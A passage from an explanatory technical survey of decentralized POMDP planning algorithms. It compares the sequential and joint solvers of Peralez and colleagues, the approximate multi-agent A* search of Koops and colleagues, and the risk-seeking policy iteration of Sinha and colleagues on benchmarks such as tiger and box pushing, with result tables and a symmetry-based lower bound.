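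Peralez and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm, one that chose the agents' rules one at a time and one that used a mixed-integer program to choose them jointly. Each run was limited to one processor core and one hour, and the table shows the best of three runs.

| Problem | Agents | Steps | One agent at a time | All agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 2 | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
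| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | over the limit |
| Tiger | 5 | 4 | 3.84 | over the limit |
| Recycling | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | over the limit |

The two versions tied on one problem and on recycling at every horizon, although Peralez and colleagues write that the sequential version outperforms the other on all the two-agent problems. The sequential version does better when the games at each step are large, either because there are more agents or because histories do not merge well. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) extends the idea to games between two opponents, where each update requires solving a linear program.

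### Recent solvers

In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) improved on the plan worth 2,366 for box pushing over 100 steps. They found one worth 2,433.5 by giving up the guarantee of an optimal plan. In their search, an agent's action depends only on its last few observations, usually no more than three, and the planner discards partial plans that have fallen behind.

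Koops and colleagues also compute an upper bound with a separate search that assumes the agents learn the true state every few steps. For box pushing the bound is 2,453.4, so their plan is within 1 per cent of the optimum. This gap to the bound is measured, unlike the estimate for a thousand firefighters, but the problem has only two agents.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) instead limits each agent to a few memory states. Each agent's policy uses its current memory state and latest observation to choose an action and the next memory state. The planner improves one agent's policy at a time, as in alternating maximization, with two changes that help it avoid poor local optima.

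The first change replaces the expected payoff by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log E\left[e^{\lambda X}\right],$$

where $X$ is the payoff and $\lambda$ is positive. This gives extra weight to high payoffs, even unlikely ones. In the game with the large house (worth 2) and the small one (worth 1), suppose agent 2 currently goes to the small house with probability 0.9. Agent 1 then expects 0.9 from the small house and 0.2 from the large one, so it goes to the small house and the team gets stuck there. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the two figures become 0.96 and 1.10, so agent 1 goes to the large house and agent 2 follows. The planner gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so that it optimises the ordinary expected payoff in the end.

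This only works while agent 2 still has some chance of going to the large house. The second change therefore mixes the old policy with the new one at each update, so that no action's probability drops to zero at once. Without the mixing, the tiger plan for 100 steps earned −200, which is what the agents get if they listen at every step. With both changes and two memory states, it earned 120.30. Sinha and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if $\lambda$ is held fixed, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

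The next table compares the results for 100 steps. For Sinha and colleagues, it lists the best value across all the numbers of memory states they tried, up to four.

| Problem | Peralez and colleagues | Koops and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.9 | 170.9 | 152.0 | 206.4 |
| Box pushing | 2,366.2 | 2,433.5 | 2,421.3 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 255.2 | 234.1 | 253.9 | 265.7 |

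No solver is best on all three problems. Koops and colleagues suspect that their method does worse on the Mars rovers because the search space is larger. Merging unlikely histories raised the method's value on that problem to 244.0.

A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Sinha and colleagues found that agents with a single memory state, who react only to their latest observation, earn 2,228.6 in box pushing, which is 92 per cent of the best known value. In the much smaller tiger problem, such agents lose 123. Special structure can also make large problems manageable. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a planner for problems in which the state and joint action determine what happens and what each agent observes, along with test problems that scale to millions of states.

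The upper bound for the tiger problem is too loose to show whether the plans are good, but adding up the values of short optimal plans gives a lower bound on the best value. This works because the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door, and swapping left and right doesn't change the problem. After finishing one plan, the agents can ignore everything they have heard and start a second plan or its mirror image. At least one of these earns no less than the second plan would from a fresh start.

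Over 100 steps, seven 12-step plans, one 9-step plan and one 7-step plan from the exact results of Koops and colleagues together earn 170.91, matching the best value in the table. Over 20 steps, a 12-step plan and an 8-step plan together earn 20.76 + 12.22 = 32.98, more than the approximate solvers of Peralez and colleagues (30.37) and Sinha and colleagues (31.58).

The gap is wider with five agents. The 8-step plan that Peralez and colleagues report earns −5.43. If the larger version of the problem has the same symmetry, using their 4-step plan twice earns at least 7.68 over the same eight steps.
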